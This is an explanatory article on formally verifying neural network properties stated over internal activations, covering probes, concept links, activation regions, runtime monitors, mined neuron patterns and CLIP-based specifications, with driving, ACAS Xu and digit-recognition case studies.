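# Specifying and verifying properties of a neural network's internal activations

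## What a specification over activations is

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in some set, including inputs that nobody has tried. A specification is a precise statement of what the network must or must not do, and a verifier is a program that either proves the specification for every input in the set or finds one that violates it. Most specifications constrain the network's inputs and outputs. A smaller body of work, on driving networks, image classifiers and lately language models, instead constrains the network's activations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes at its internal layers. Researchers do this because conditions such as "the road bends right" or "this request is harmful" have no known formula in pixels or words, but there is some evidence that networks represent many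 such conditions in their activations in a fairly simple form.

### The standard query

A network is a function f that turns an input vector x into an output vector f(x). Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the usual form of the query, with X a set of inputs and ψ a condition on the output:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

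A verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) fails. Showing that no such x exists proves the property. Researchers most often study local robustness, where X contains every image within a small distance of one photograph and ψ requires the classifier to give each image the same label as the photograph. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), a paper on a tool for writing specifications, describes the field as still centred on this kind of property.

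Richer conditions are easy to write when the input coordinates have known meanings. In a credit model whose third coordinate is the applicant's age, "applicants under 50" is a single inequality. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition of the annual verification competition, which includes an aircraft collision-avoidance network with only five inputs.

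An image has no input coordinate for a property such as a bend in the road. A bend can appear in any lane position, light or weather, and *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues) calls it practically impossible to express one as constraints on the input variables. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Talking with Verifiers* that a bird's beak sits on different pixels in every photograph, so "the beak is hidden" does not refer to a fixed set of coordinates. The underlying reason, which Bollig (2026) gives in *Verification of Neural Networks*, is that anyone who could define mathematically when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network.

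One way around this is to put an image generator in front of the network. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator turns five input numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead, into a camera image, so the specification can constrain the distance directly. The proof covers the images the generator can produce, which may not include those a real camera records.

### Encoder, head and three forms of specification

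The alternative is to cut the network at some layer. The encoder, enc, is everything before the cut, and the head is everything after it, so f(x) = head(enc(x)). The activation is the vector h = enc(x). *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) verifies an image classifier whose encoder turns a photograph into 512 numbers. The head then turns those numbers into ten class scores with a single linear layer.

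Now suppose there is a function p on activations that is at or above a threshold τ when a concept is present and below it otherwise. Three forms of specification recur, each over some region R of activations:

- *Concept implies output*: for every h in R, if p(h) ≥ τ, then head(h) satisfies ψ. (If the road bends right, the network does not steer far left.)
- *Output implies concept*: for every h in R, if head(h) selects a given class, then p(h) ≥ τ. (If the label is "truck", wheels are present.)
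- *Concept never present*: for every h in R, p(h) < τ. (No activation in R is a deceptive one.)

The head does not appear in the last formula at all, so there everything rests on p and R.

Mangal and colleagues prove that a specification holds for the whole network on X if and only if it holds for the head on R, provided that p depends on the input only through h and that R is exactly enc(X), the set of activations that the inputs in X produce. For all but small networks, enc(X) is too complicated to write down, so in practice people replace it with something simpler, usually a box.

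They scale better, because a head can be small even when the network is huge. Verifiers still struggle with some modern architectures. The team that proposed one of the competition's benchmarks deliberately made its two vision transformers shallow and narrow, with about 70,000 parameters each.

In early 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) listed properties of hidden neurons among the things that VNN-LIB, the field's common query format, could not express. Version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025) announced that December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, can express them. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give an example query that names a hidden vector of 128 numbers inside an image network and requires its first entry to be at least 0.5. The solver still has to search for an image that produces the required hidden values,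 so the problem includes the whole encoder. Searching over the hidden vector h directly removes the encoder, but then there is no guarantee that any input produces h.

### Probes, concept directions and features

The oldest source of the function p is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept in activations. People label inputs as having the concept or not, run the network on them, record the activations, and fit the classifier to the labels. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, p(h) = w·h + b.

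A concept direction is a vector in activation space along which a concept is supposed to vary. It is commonly either the weight vector w of a linear probe or the average activation on inputs that have the concept minus the average on inputs that lack it. Projecting h onto the direction gives a score, and a threshold turns it into a yes or no.

Both rely on a conjecture called the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) formulates it as the claim that an activation is roughly a fixed vector plus a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by a non-negative number for how strongly its concept is present. A network presumably encodes many more concepts than its activation has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and the score for one concept picks up some interference from others. The support for the hypothesis is empirical. *Same Concept, Different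 Directions* (2026) notes that linear probes often succeed and that steering, which means adding a direction to the activation while the model runs, often changes behaviour in the expected way.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one wide hidden layer, trained without labels to rebuild an activation from a few active hidden units. Each hidden unit is a feature. It has a strength, which is zero on most inputs, and a direction that it contributes to the rebuilt activation. After training, a person or another model looks at the inputs on which a feature is active and labels it in words. The label can be wrong or too narrow. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), whose title suggests such an error, treats the relation between features and human concepts as an open question.

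A linear probe, a projection onto a direction and a unit of the simplest kind of SAE all amount to comparing a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, so a verifier can handle them in much the same way.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

A bounding verifier pushes ranges through the network layer by layer. The ranges contain every possible value but can be wider than necessary. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which both lie between −2 and 2. The sum of these two results is 2·x1, which also lies between −2 and 2, but a method that tracks only ranges gives −4 to 4. Better methods use linear inequalities, which capture how the two results depend on the same inputs. Both kinds of method are sound, meaning that they never report a false specification as true, but they may return "unknown". An exact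 verifier also splits the problem into cases. A ReLU, the most common unit in such networks, outputs max(0, z), which is linear once the sign of z is fixed. The verifier therefore treats z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately, bounds each case again, and repeats until every case has an answer or time runs out. The number of cases can double with every unit, and the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The tool that won the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines fast linear bounds with this kind of splitting. Roy and colleagues note that many of these tools assume real-number arithmetic, whereas deployed networks use rounded floating-point arithmetic.

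### A worked example

Let the activation be h = (h1, h2), with both entries between 0 and 1, so R is the unit square. The output is y = h1 − h2. The probe is p = h1 + h2 − 1, and the concept counts as present when p ≥ 0.5. The specification to prove is that y never exceeds 0.6 when the concept is present.

Without the condition, the specification fails because y reaches 1 at (1, 0). The condition ensures that h1 + h2 is at least 1.5. Since y = 2·h1 − (h1 + h2) and 2·h1 is at most 2, y is at most 0.5, a value it reaches at (1, 0.5), so the specification holds.

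The other two forms are both false on the same square. "If y ≥ 0.5, then the concept is present" is false because at (1, 0) the output is 1 and the probe is 0. "The concept is never present" is false because the probe reaches 1 at (1, 1). The latter is true on a smaller square with sides from 0 to 0.7, where the probe cannot exceed 0.4.

The proof uses the probe's coefficients and threshold but not what p means, so it would be unchanged if the engineer had trained p on the wrong labels and happened to get the same values. Suppose p is meant to detect right-hand bends, and a photograph of a right-hand bend has the activation (0.9, 0.2). The probe gives 0.1 and misses the bend, and the output y is 0.7. The theorem about p is still true, but the sentence "when the road bends right, y is at most 0.6" is false.

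The theorem establishes the sentence if the concept link holds, meaning that p reaches its threshold exactly when the concept is present. Mangal and colleagues say that their verification is sound only relative to the function that stands in for each concept. The form of the specification determines which errors in p can leave a proved specification false of the actual concept. For "concept implies output" and "concept never present", these are misses, because the proof skips inputs that do have the concept. For "output implies concept", they are false alarms, because the proof accepts inputs that lack it. In each case, the other kind of error mostly makes the specification harder to prove.

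### Two ways an activation region can be wrong

The region R can also fail to match enc(X), even with a perfect probe.

The region may contain activations that no input produces. Suppose the encoder in the example never yields an h1 above 0.8. Then, whenever the probe is at least 0.5, the output on any actual input is at most 2 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.1. A verifier that works on the full unit square still rejects the specification "y is at most 0.2" and returns (1, 0.5) as a counterexample. Using too large a region is safe, because a proof over it still covers every input of interest, but it causes some proofs to fail and wastes time on counterexamples that no input produces.

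R may instead omit activations that inputs do produce, which is the more dangerous error. Suppose an engineer records activations on a dataset, sees no entry above 0.8, and takes the square with sides from 0 to 0.8 as R. The verifier proves that y is at most 0.1 when the concept is present. In deployment, an input produces the activation (1, 0.5), the probe correctly gives 0.5, and y is 0.5. The theorem does not cover that input, and the verifier's answer does not show the omission.

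Propagating ranges from the full set of possible inputs through the encoder gives a region that omits nothing but is too large. When Cheng and colleagues started from every possible pixel value, they always got counterexample images that experts rejected as unlike anything a camera would see, such as images without any texture. The usual alternative is a box from the lowest to the highest value of each activation entry over a dataset. Such a box generally leaves out extremes that the dataset doesn't contain and includes combinations of values that never occur together (a box over 512 entries has 2^512 corners). Describing the realistic inputs exactly would remove the difficulty, but Mangal and colleagues call that an unsolved problem. A program that checks at runtime whether each new activation falls inside R can at least warn when one that R omits occurs.

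The mismatch is extreme in language models. A prompt is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) of limited length, so there are only finitely many prompts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) shows that the activations prompts can produce are scattered points, and that steering almost surely moves the model off those points. Any box with some volume therefore consists almost entirely of activations that no prompt produces.

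The head's continuity makes this less of a problem. If an activation violates a specification by a clear margin, nearby activations do too, and some prompt may produce one of them. But finding a prompt that matches a counterexample in activation space takes a separate search, which can fail.

Anyone reading a guarantee of this kind therefore needs to know what is proved, in which of the three forms and at what threshold. They also need to know which region the proof covers and how that region compares with the activations that inputs produce. Finally, they need to know what supports the concept link, since the verifier's proof cannot.

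## A driving network checked under a learned description of the road

Some driving networks can be verified without a learned description of the road, because their inputs already describe it. Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, verified a motorway motion predictor that takes 84 numbers as input, including data on the nearest vehicle in each direction. "There is a vehicle on the left" can therefore be written as a constraint on the inputs, and a solver can look for the largest leftward speed that the network suggests under that constraint. For five networks trained on the same data, this maximum ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second. The solver never found the maximum for a sixth, larger network, but after about three hours it proved that the speed cannot exceed 3 metres per second.

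Two years later, Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove something similar about a direct perception network that Audi had developed. The network computes the few quantities a controller needs directly from a camera image, without first listing the vehicles and lane markings in view. It outputs the next waypoint (the point the car should drive towards) and an orientation, and it runs as a standby system. The researchers wanted to show that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right.

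### Learning the condition from examples

The steering half of that sentence is easy to write as linear inequalities on the network's output. For the half about the road, Cheng and colleagues trained a probe, which they call an input property characterizer, on a layer close to the output. The probe need not be linear, and it outputs 1 if the road bends right and 0 otherwise.

They require the characterizer to classify every training image correctly, and assume it also classifies every other input correctly. This assumption, which they call perfect generalization, is the concept link.

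Write p for the characterizer and B for the set of forbidden outputs. The solver's question is:

is there an activation h with p(h) = 1 and head(h) in B?

A short lemma shows that the method remains sound without the encoder. Suppose some image of a right bend made the network suggest steering far left, and let h be the activation for that image. By assumption p(h) = 1, and head(h) is in B, so h is a vector the solver is searching for. If no vector of the right length meets both conditions, no such image exists. The argument still works when the solver searches a smaller set, as long as the set contains every activation that an input can produce. A direct perception network can have millions of neurons, but the solver only has to handle those after the cut and those in the characterizer.

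### Shrinking the search to activations seen on the road

Searching all activation vectors is sound but rarely proves anything. The head is mostly weighted sums, so arbitrarily large activations usually allow an arbitrarily bad waypoint. Propagating the range of pixel values through the encoder gives finite bounds, but those bounds led to counterexample images without any texture.

Cheng and colleagues therefore use a box that spans the lowest to the highest value each neuron takes on the training images. The box was often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between adjacent neurons in the layer. Suppose two adjacent neurons each range from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.2. The box contains the point (0, 1), although nothing like it occurs in the data. The difference constraint removes that point and leaves 36% of the box's area. The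 constraint is linear, so the solver can use it directly. But the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so the method tightens the region for some pairs and ignores others that may be just as closely related.

The paper acknowledges that a region built this way can omit activations that real roads produce, so it adds a runtime monitor. While the car drives, the monitor compares each new activation with the recorded ranges and differences, and raises a warning if any of them is exceeded. The proof assumes that the activation lies in the region, and the monitor checks this assumption on every frame, a pattern engineers call assume-guarantee reasoning. The proof does not apply to frames that trigger a warning.

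The monitor does not check the characterizer. If the characterizer misses a right bend, the activation can still be well inside the region, so the monitor gives no warning even though the proof does not apply.

### What the team proved about the Audi network

The late layers of the Audi network contain only ReLUs and batch normalization, which after training just rescales and shifts each value. An exact solver can handle both. The team turned the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. To do this, they adapted *nn-dependability-kit*, an open-source toolbox that Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) introduced for safety engineering of driving networks. The training images came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes.

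Using the region from the training data, the solver proved that the network cannot suggest steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. The guarantee applies only if the monitor raises no alarm and the characterizer misses no right bends.

The team could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight ahead on a right bend. They suspect the main reason is a limitation of the network itself. They may be right, but the proof could also have failed for other reasons. The region still contains activations that no image produces, and some of them may violate the property. The characterizer may also output 1 on some nearly straight roads, where steering straight is correct. The margin is much smaller than in the property they did prove, so small errors of either kind matter more. A photograph of a right bend on which the network suggests going straight would support the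 team's explanation, but the paper reports none.

For some other conditions, the method failed earlier, at the stage of training the characterizer. A characterizer for traffic in adjacent lanes did hardly better than a fair coin flip. The team explains this using the information bottleneck theory of neural networks, which holds that a network mapping a large input to a small output gradually discards information irrelevant to the output over its layers. Traffic in the next lane may not affect the waypoint this network computes, in which case a late layer would contain no trace of it.

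If that is what happened, the head cannot respond to adjacent traffic, because its input carries no information about that traffic. A rule such as "never steer left when there is a car on the left" could then hold only if the network practically never steers left. So a failed characterizer can be a sign that the network violates the specification, and Cheng and colleagues expect that more data or adversarial changes to images would produce a counterexample. Cutting the network at an earlier layer might recover the information, but the solver would then have more layers to analyse. The paper does not report trying this.

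### When the characterizer misses a bend

Perfect generalization is a lot to assume of any classifier, and the paper also considers what remains without it. For an input drawn at random, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Characterizer outputs 1 | α | β |
| Characterizer outputs 0 | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The specification has the form "concept implies output", so once proved, it can be false only when there is a miss. A miss has probability γ, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the proof gives only a statistical guarantee, with probability 1 − γ.

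The reasoning behind the figure is simple. A violation requires a right bend and a far-left output. If the characterizer outputs 1, the proof rules this out, so every violation falls in the γ cell and the probability of a violation is at most γ. (This takes for granted that the activation lies in the region; a full bound also has to account for inputs that leave it.)

Because γ is a share of all inputs rather than of right bends, 1 − γ can be high even when the proof leaves out a sizable share of right bends. Suppose 5% of frames show a right bend and the characterizer misses one in ten of them. Then γ is 0.5%, and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%. But the specification is only about right bends, and the proof doesn't cover one in ten of those frames.

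The claim requires all the data used to train the characterizer to be safe. A footnote defines this to mean that if a training image shows a right bend and the characterizer outputs 0, the driving network's output on that image must not be a forbidden one. Anyone can check this by running the network on those images. The original requirement of perfect training rules out such images, so the safety condition matters only once that requirement is dropped. The bound does not depend on the condition. The condition prevents a safety claim for a network that already fails on a known example, but it gives little information about misses on new roads.

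The paper gives no value for γ for the Audi characterizers. The training images can't be used to estimate it, because the characterizer is trained to make no errors on them. An estimate requires newly labelled images from the roads where the car will drive.

### What the group changed afterwards

Cheng and various co-authors later published a series of papers on the region and the monitor, but the characterizer mostly disappears from them. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) restate the verification problem as only whether any activation in the box leads to an unsafe output. That suits outputs that are unsafe on every road, but it cannot express a rule that applies only on right bends. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes writing formal specifications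 over learned representations as an open challenge.

*Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019) does without a characterizer by changing how the driving network is trained. Training penalizes the network whenever a change of up to κ in each entry of an inner activation could move the output more than a tolerance Δ away from the correct label. If the penalty reaches zero on the whole training set, any input whose activation lies within κ of a training image's activation in every entry gets an output within Δ of that image's label. The label of a right-bend image already points right, so nobody has to define "right bend" separately. But the guarantee covers only these small boxes around training activations, and an image of a new road may produce an activation outside all of them.

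Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, found that the monitor gave a false alarm on 0.62% of inputs on a laboratory race track, which would be about one every 16 seconds at ten frames per second. Cheng then widened the recorded patterns to include everything a slightly altered training image could produce. This reduced false alarms to 0.125% of inputs, and the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors never gave a false alarm but hardly ever gave a warning.

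Sometimes a warning means that the region was too small and should be enlarged, which invalidates the old proof. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse most of that proof. They check whether the enlarged set of activations, after passing through a couple of layers, still fits inside the bounds that the old proof established there. If it does, the rest of the proof still holds. On a one-tenth-scale car, this took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original verification time.

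An activation inside the region is no evidence that the network is right. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an earlier monitor that records which neurons are on or off. In its most permissive setting on handwritten digits, the monitor flagged 0.6% of the images, and the network had misclassified roughly a third of those. Since the network misclassified 1.19% of all images, the monitor caught only about one error in six. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) found more generally that good results at detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety.

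Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) responded in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* with two requirements a monitor must meet before it can support a safety claim. Every input it accepts must come from the conditions the system was designed for, and the network must be reliable on all of those inputs. They propose testing both requirements statistically, on data that deliberately includes conditions outside the intended ones. Such monitors cannot check some of the intended conditions. If the car may only drive in Munich, for example, activations are unlikely to show that it is in another German city.

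Error rates such as γ also depend on where the car drives. In the example above, if the car moves to a road where 20% of frames show right bends, γ rises from 0.5% to 2% with the same characterizer, perhaps without any warning. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, propose a correction that needs no new labels. The car records only histograms of its network's neuron values. Engineers then find the largest subset of the original test set whose histograms match, and measure the error rate on that subset. So far they have tried the method only on handwritten digits, where the selected images mostly came closer to the new mix of digits than the full test set did.

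By 2023 part of the group had given up on deterministic guarantees. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) call them infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. They propose sorting recorded activations into many small boxes, some containing correct decisions and others wrong ones. The labelled examples in each box give a statement of the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the error rate here is at most ε". A separate estimate gives the probability that a future input lands in any of the boxes. They leave combining the two into a single guarantee to future work.

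## Neuron activation patterns used as specifications

Starting from a human concept is risky because the chosen layer may contain no information about it, as the failed characterizer for adjacent traffic shows. Another line of work starts from the network instead. A ReLU neuron is off when it outputs zero and on when its output is positive. An activation pattern requires certain neurons to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest free. The inputs that meet these requirements form the region, and the specification is that the network gives all of them the same label. Cheng's early monitors already recorded which neurons were on, but only to detect unfamiliar inputs.

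### Rules learned by a decision tree

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for rules of the form "if these neurons in an inner layer have these states, the output has property P", where P is usually a particular label. They run the network on a dataset, record which neurons in the layer are on and whether P holds for each input, and fit a decision tree to these records. The tree branches on one neuron's state at a time, so each path from the root to a leaf is a pattern of neuron states. If P holds for every input at a leaf, the path becomes a candidate rule.

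At this stage the rule is only a regularity in the data, so a verifier tries to prove it for every input that follows the pattern. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the researchers strengthen the pattern by adding every neuron in the layer whose state is the same for all the data that follow the rule. If the proof still fails, they fix the whole layer to the states that a single input produces. If that fails too, they discard the rule.

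They tried this on ACAS Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks for drones. For the advisory "clear of conflict", the tree produced a rule that 109,417 of 384,221 inputs satisfied. The verifier could prove it only after two rounds of strengthening, and a version used in a later proof fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The proved rule may therefore cover far fewer inputs than the learned one.

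A proved pattern can also split a hard proof in two. One can prove that inputs in a region A always lead to output B by showing that A implies the pattern, using only the layers up to the pattern, and that the pattern implies B. This cut the time for one ACAS Xu proof from 31 minutes to 7.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the method into a tool of the same name, whose rules can also compare a neuron's value with a threshold. Like the proof about the driving network, the tool's proofs cover only a box drawn from data, in this case from the training inputs that follow the rule. If a proof fails, the tool tries again with the layer's values fixed to those of one input, and if that fails, with the input itself fixed. The last attempt always succeeds, but it covers only that input, and running the network on it would show the same result.

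On handwritten digits, Prophecy proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. But the rule constrains the network's last layer, whose ten neurons are presumably the scores for the ten digits. It requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and eight of the other nine to stay below 1,800, which is close to requiring that 5 has the highest score. A rule for the digit 2, one layer earlier, covered only 18% of the 2s in the test data. For this rule, the verifier ruled out six of the nine wrong labels and ran out of time on the other three.

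### One pattern for a whole class

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) look for a single pattern per class, across all layers. They do this because proofs of local robustness around training images can fail to cover test images. The largest balls in the 2021 verification competition allowed each pixel of a digit image to change by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two images of the same digit always differ by much more than that in some pixel, since a slightly shifted pen stroke turns black pixels white. For one test image of a 1, the nearest training image was 0.53 away, but the network misread an image only 0.2 away from that training image. A ball around the training image large enough to contain the test image would also contain the misread image, so no verifier could prove the network robust on it.

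Mining a pattern starts with choosing a tolerance δ, say 0.99, and measuring the share of the class's training images that turn each neuron on. The pattern requires a neuron to be on if this share is at least δ, requires it to be off if the share is at most 1 − δ, and otherwise leaves it free. Lowering δ brings more neurons into the pattern, which makes the region smaller. The tolerance applies to each neuron separately, so the share of images that meet all the requirements at once can be well below 99%.

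A pattern also makes verification easier because it fixes the sign of the input z to every ReLU it includes. If the neuron must be on, the verifier replaces max(0, z) with z and adds the constraint z ≥ 0. If it must be off, the verifier replaces max(0, z) with 0 and adds the constraint z ≤ 0. It doesn't need a case split for either kind of neuron. A pattern that fixed every neuron would make the whole network one linear function on the region.

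Here is a small example with two inputs, x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and three neurons:

- n1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- n2 = max(0, 0.3 − x2)
- n3 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The network labels an input A if y = n1 + n2 − 2·n3 is positive, and B otherwise. Suppose the training inputs of class A are (0.6, 0.2), (0.5, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2). All three turn n1 and n2 on and leave n3 off, so the mined pattern is "n1 on, n2 on, n3 off". Under this pattern, y = (x1 − x2) + (0.3 − x2). Both brackets are positive, so the label is always A. The input (0.5, 0.4) is also labeled A, with y = 0.1, but the theorem doesn't cover it because n2 is off.

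### How much the patterns cover

Geng and colleagues proved that a benchmark network for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, gives the label 1 to every possible image that follows the δ = 0.99 pattern for that digit. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern. Balls around the training images cover none of these test images.

The paper reports a proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1, but it counts matches for all ten digits. Added up over the 10,000 test images, they are:

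| Tolerance δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

The broad patterns fail verification. At δ = 1, the pattern for the digit 1 covers 99% of the test images of a 1, but the verifier found images that follow it but that the network misreads, even within 0.2 of a single training image. An image can also follow the patterns of two digits at once when δ = 1, but the researchers proved that no such image exists for any pair of digits when δ = 0.99.

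They also combined patterns with balls, so each proof covers only images that lie in the ball and follow the pattern. They chose images for which the competition had already found an adversarial example, a slightly altered copy that the network mislabels. On MNIST, with δ = 0.99, they obtained proofs for six of seven such images at a radius of 0.3.

The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the network has 2,568 ReLUs. No pattern exists at δ = 1. At δ = 0.9 and a radius of 0.12, which the paper describes as ten times the earlier bound, the verifier succeeded for three of seven images, checking only one wrong label for each. On MNIST, patterns mined at δ = 0.9 match only 8% of test images, so the CIFAR-10 regions may be narrow too.

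An attacker can still use the known adversarial examples, because they don't follow the pattern and so lie outside the region these proofs cover. As with the driving network, an operator needs a runtime monitor to benefit from the proofs. Here, the monitor must check whether each new input follows the pattern.

### Removing neurons the proof does not need

A mined pattern usually contains neurons that the proof doesn't need. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how to find a minimal pattern, one that the verifier can prove but can no longer prove if any requirement is dropped. The basic algorithm drops the requirement on one neuron at a time and calls the verifier, restoring the requirement if the proof fails. One pass is enough because a requirement that the proof needs will still be needed after others are dropped.

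In the example above, suppose the algorithm first tries dropping the requirement on n2. With n1 on and n3 off, y is at least n1 and therefore positive, so n2 can stay free, and the theorem now covers (0.5, 0.4). The other two requirements have to stay, because without "n1 on" the input (0.2, 0.6) gives y = 0 and the label B, and without "n3 off" the input (1, 0.8) gives y = −1.4. If the algorithm had started with n1, it would have ended with "n2 on" alone, because when n2 is on, x2 is below 0.3 and n3 is never large enough to make y negative. A network can therefore have several minimal patterns of different sizes.

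On the MNIST network, which has 1,024 hidden neurons, the pattern for the digit 0 shrank from 751 neurons to 480, and its coverage of test images rose from 72% to 99%. This took 751 verifier calls with a limit of five minutes each. When a call timed out, the neuron stayed in the pattern, so the result may not be strictly minimal. A randomized version that frees many neurons at once needed only 33 calls and reached 93% coverage with 532 neurons. (The starting pattern for the digit 1 covers 70% of test images here, against 84% in the 2023 paper, although both papers use δ = 0.99 and the same benchmark network.)

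Geng and colleagues write that verifying patterns is currently impossible for a network as large as VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they studied. They instead estimated patterns from adversarial examples by keeping the neurons whose state differs between the mined pattern and the attack. These patterns rejected every adversarial image in their test. But the attacks were designed only to change the label, and an attacker who knew the pattern could also try to satisfy it.

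### What a theorem without a concept establishes

A proved pattern can't fail in the way the driving network's characterizer could, because its specification doesn't depend on a concept that a probe could miss. The theorem holds for the network regardless of what the images show. However, it establishes only that inputs sharing the pattern get the same label, not that the label is correct.

A proof about a small ball around a training image bears on correctness, if only in that tiny region, because a person labelled the image and a barely altered copy of a 1 is still a 1. No person has labelled an activation pattern, so a proof about the pattern can be valid even when the network's label is wrong. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a 1 that their network misreads as a 2, extracted its pattern and computed a box of images around it. The network provably labels every image in the box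 a 2.

Geng and colleagues suggest that their verified pattern is, to some extent, a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. That seems too generous, because the pattern leaves out 16% of the 1s in the test set and accepts every array of pixels that produces the right neuron states, whether or not a person would see a 1 in it. The better evidence is in the table, where only 24 of 7,839 matches (0.3%) at δ = 0.99 involve an image with a different label. They argue that the human label is wrong in many of these cases, and they may be right, but someone had to look at the images to judge. The connection between pattern and digit rests on these counts and judgements, not on the proof.

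The theorem also adds little for a single image, because checking the activation pattern requires running the network, which already produces the label. It is more useful for statements about whole regions of inputs and as an intermediate step in other proofs.

### Attaching meaning to patterns

Prophecy's developers and users have tried several ways to connect patterns to something people care about. The most convincing case is ACAS Xu, whose inputs are named quantities, so Gopinath and colleagues could translate patterns into ranges of distance, angle and speed and show them to domain experts. One result was that the speeds of the two aircraft make no difference to the "clear of conflict" advisory at a certain distance and pair of angles. The experts confirmed that this was valid and new to them. With images, the same translation gives ranges of pixel values, so a developer has to look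 at sample pictures and guess what they have in common.

Another way is to replace the label in the rule with a feature that people can name, which Gopinath and colleagues describe as a link to high-level requirements. The decision tree is then a probe, and the rule again depends on a link between activations and a concept, so a verifier can't prove a rule such as "if these neurons are on, the feature is present".

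The same obstacle arises when the property is correctness. Prophecy can learn rules for when a network is right or wrong, and a runtime monitor can compare how many rules of each kind a new input satisfies. But the developers noted that proving such a rule for a network that predicts aerofoil noise would require the ideal output for every possible input, which nobody has. They instead checked that the outputs stay close to the range seen on the training inputs that satisfy the rule, so a wrong prediction within that range would pass.

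Some researchers use patterns only to define the box for a proof and take the concepts from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Prophecy's developers tried to learn rules that predict when CLIP correctly classifies photographs of cars and trucks. They had 497 photographs and 263,168 activation values for each, so a decision tree could easily find thresholds that fit by chance. The rule for correct answers was right every time on the training photographs, but CLIP was correct on only 67% of the test photographs that satisfied it. The developers see potential in this, but their precision and recall figures imply that CLIP classified 100 test photographs correctly and 49 incorrectly, so its accuracy on the whole test set was also 67%.

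## Specifications in words through a vision-language model

CLIP can also supply the concepts. Cheng and colleagues needed labelled images for every condition they wanted to state about the road. Mangal and colleagues avoid this labelling by describing a concept in a caption and using CLIP to turn the caption into a direction in activation space.

CLIP is a vision-language model with an image encoder and a text encoder, which both output vectors in the same space, here of 512 dimensions. Training pushes the vectors of an image and its caption towards the same direction. Cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|), measures how well two vectors a and b match. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. To classify a photograph with CLIP, one writes a caption for each class, such as "an image of a truck", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the photograph.

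### A language of comparisons

Mangal and colleagues write specifications in a small language, Con_spec, with two basic statements about an image x:

- con1 > con2, the *strength predicate*, is true if the concept con1 is more strongly present in x than con2.
- predict(c) is true if the network gives x the label c.

"And", "or" and "not" combine these statements. The abbreviation hasCon(con) means that con is stronger than every other concept on a list, which in practice contains only concepts irrelevant to the image. A developer can then write:

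hasCon(metallic) and hasCon(wheels) and not hasCon(ears) ⇒ predict(truck) or predict(car)

The study mainly checks specifications of the reverse form, "output implies concept", such as predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears. Mangal and colleagues regard these as formal explanations because they require the network to predict "truck" for the right reasons.

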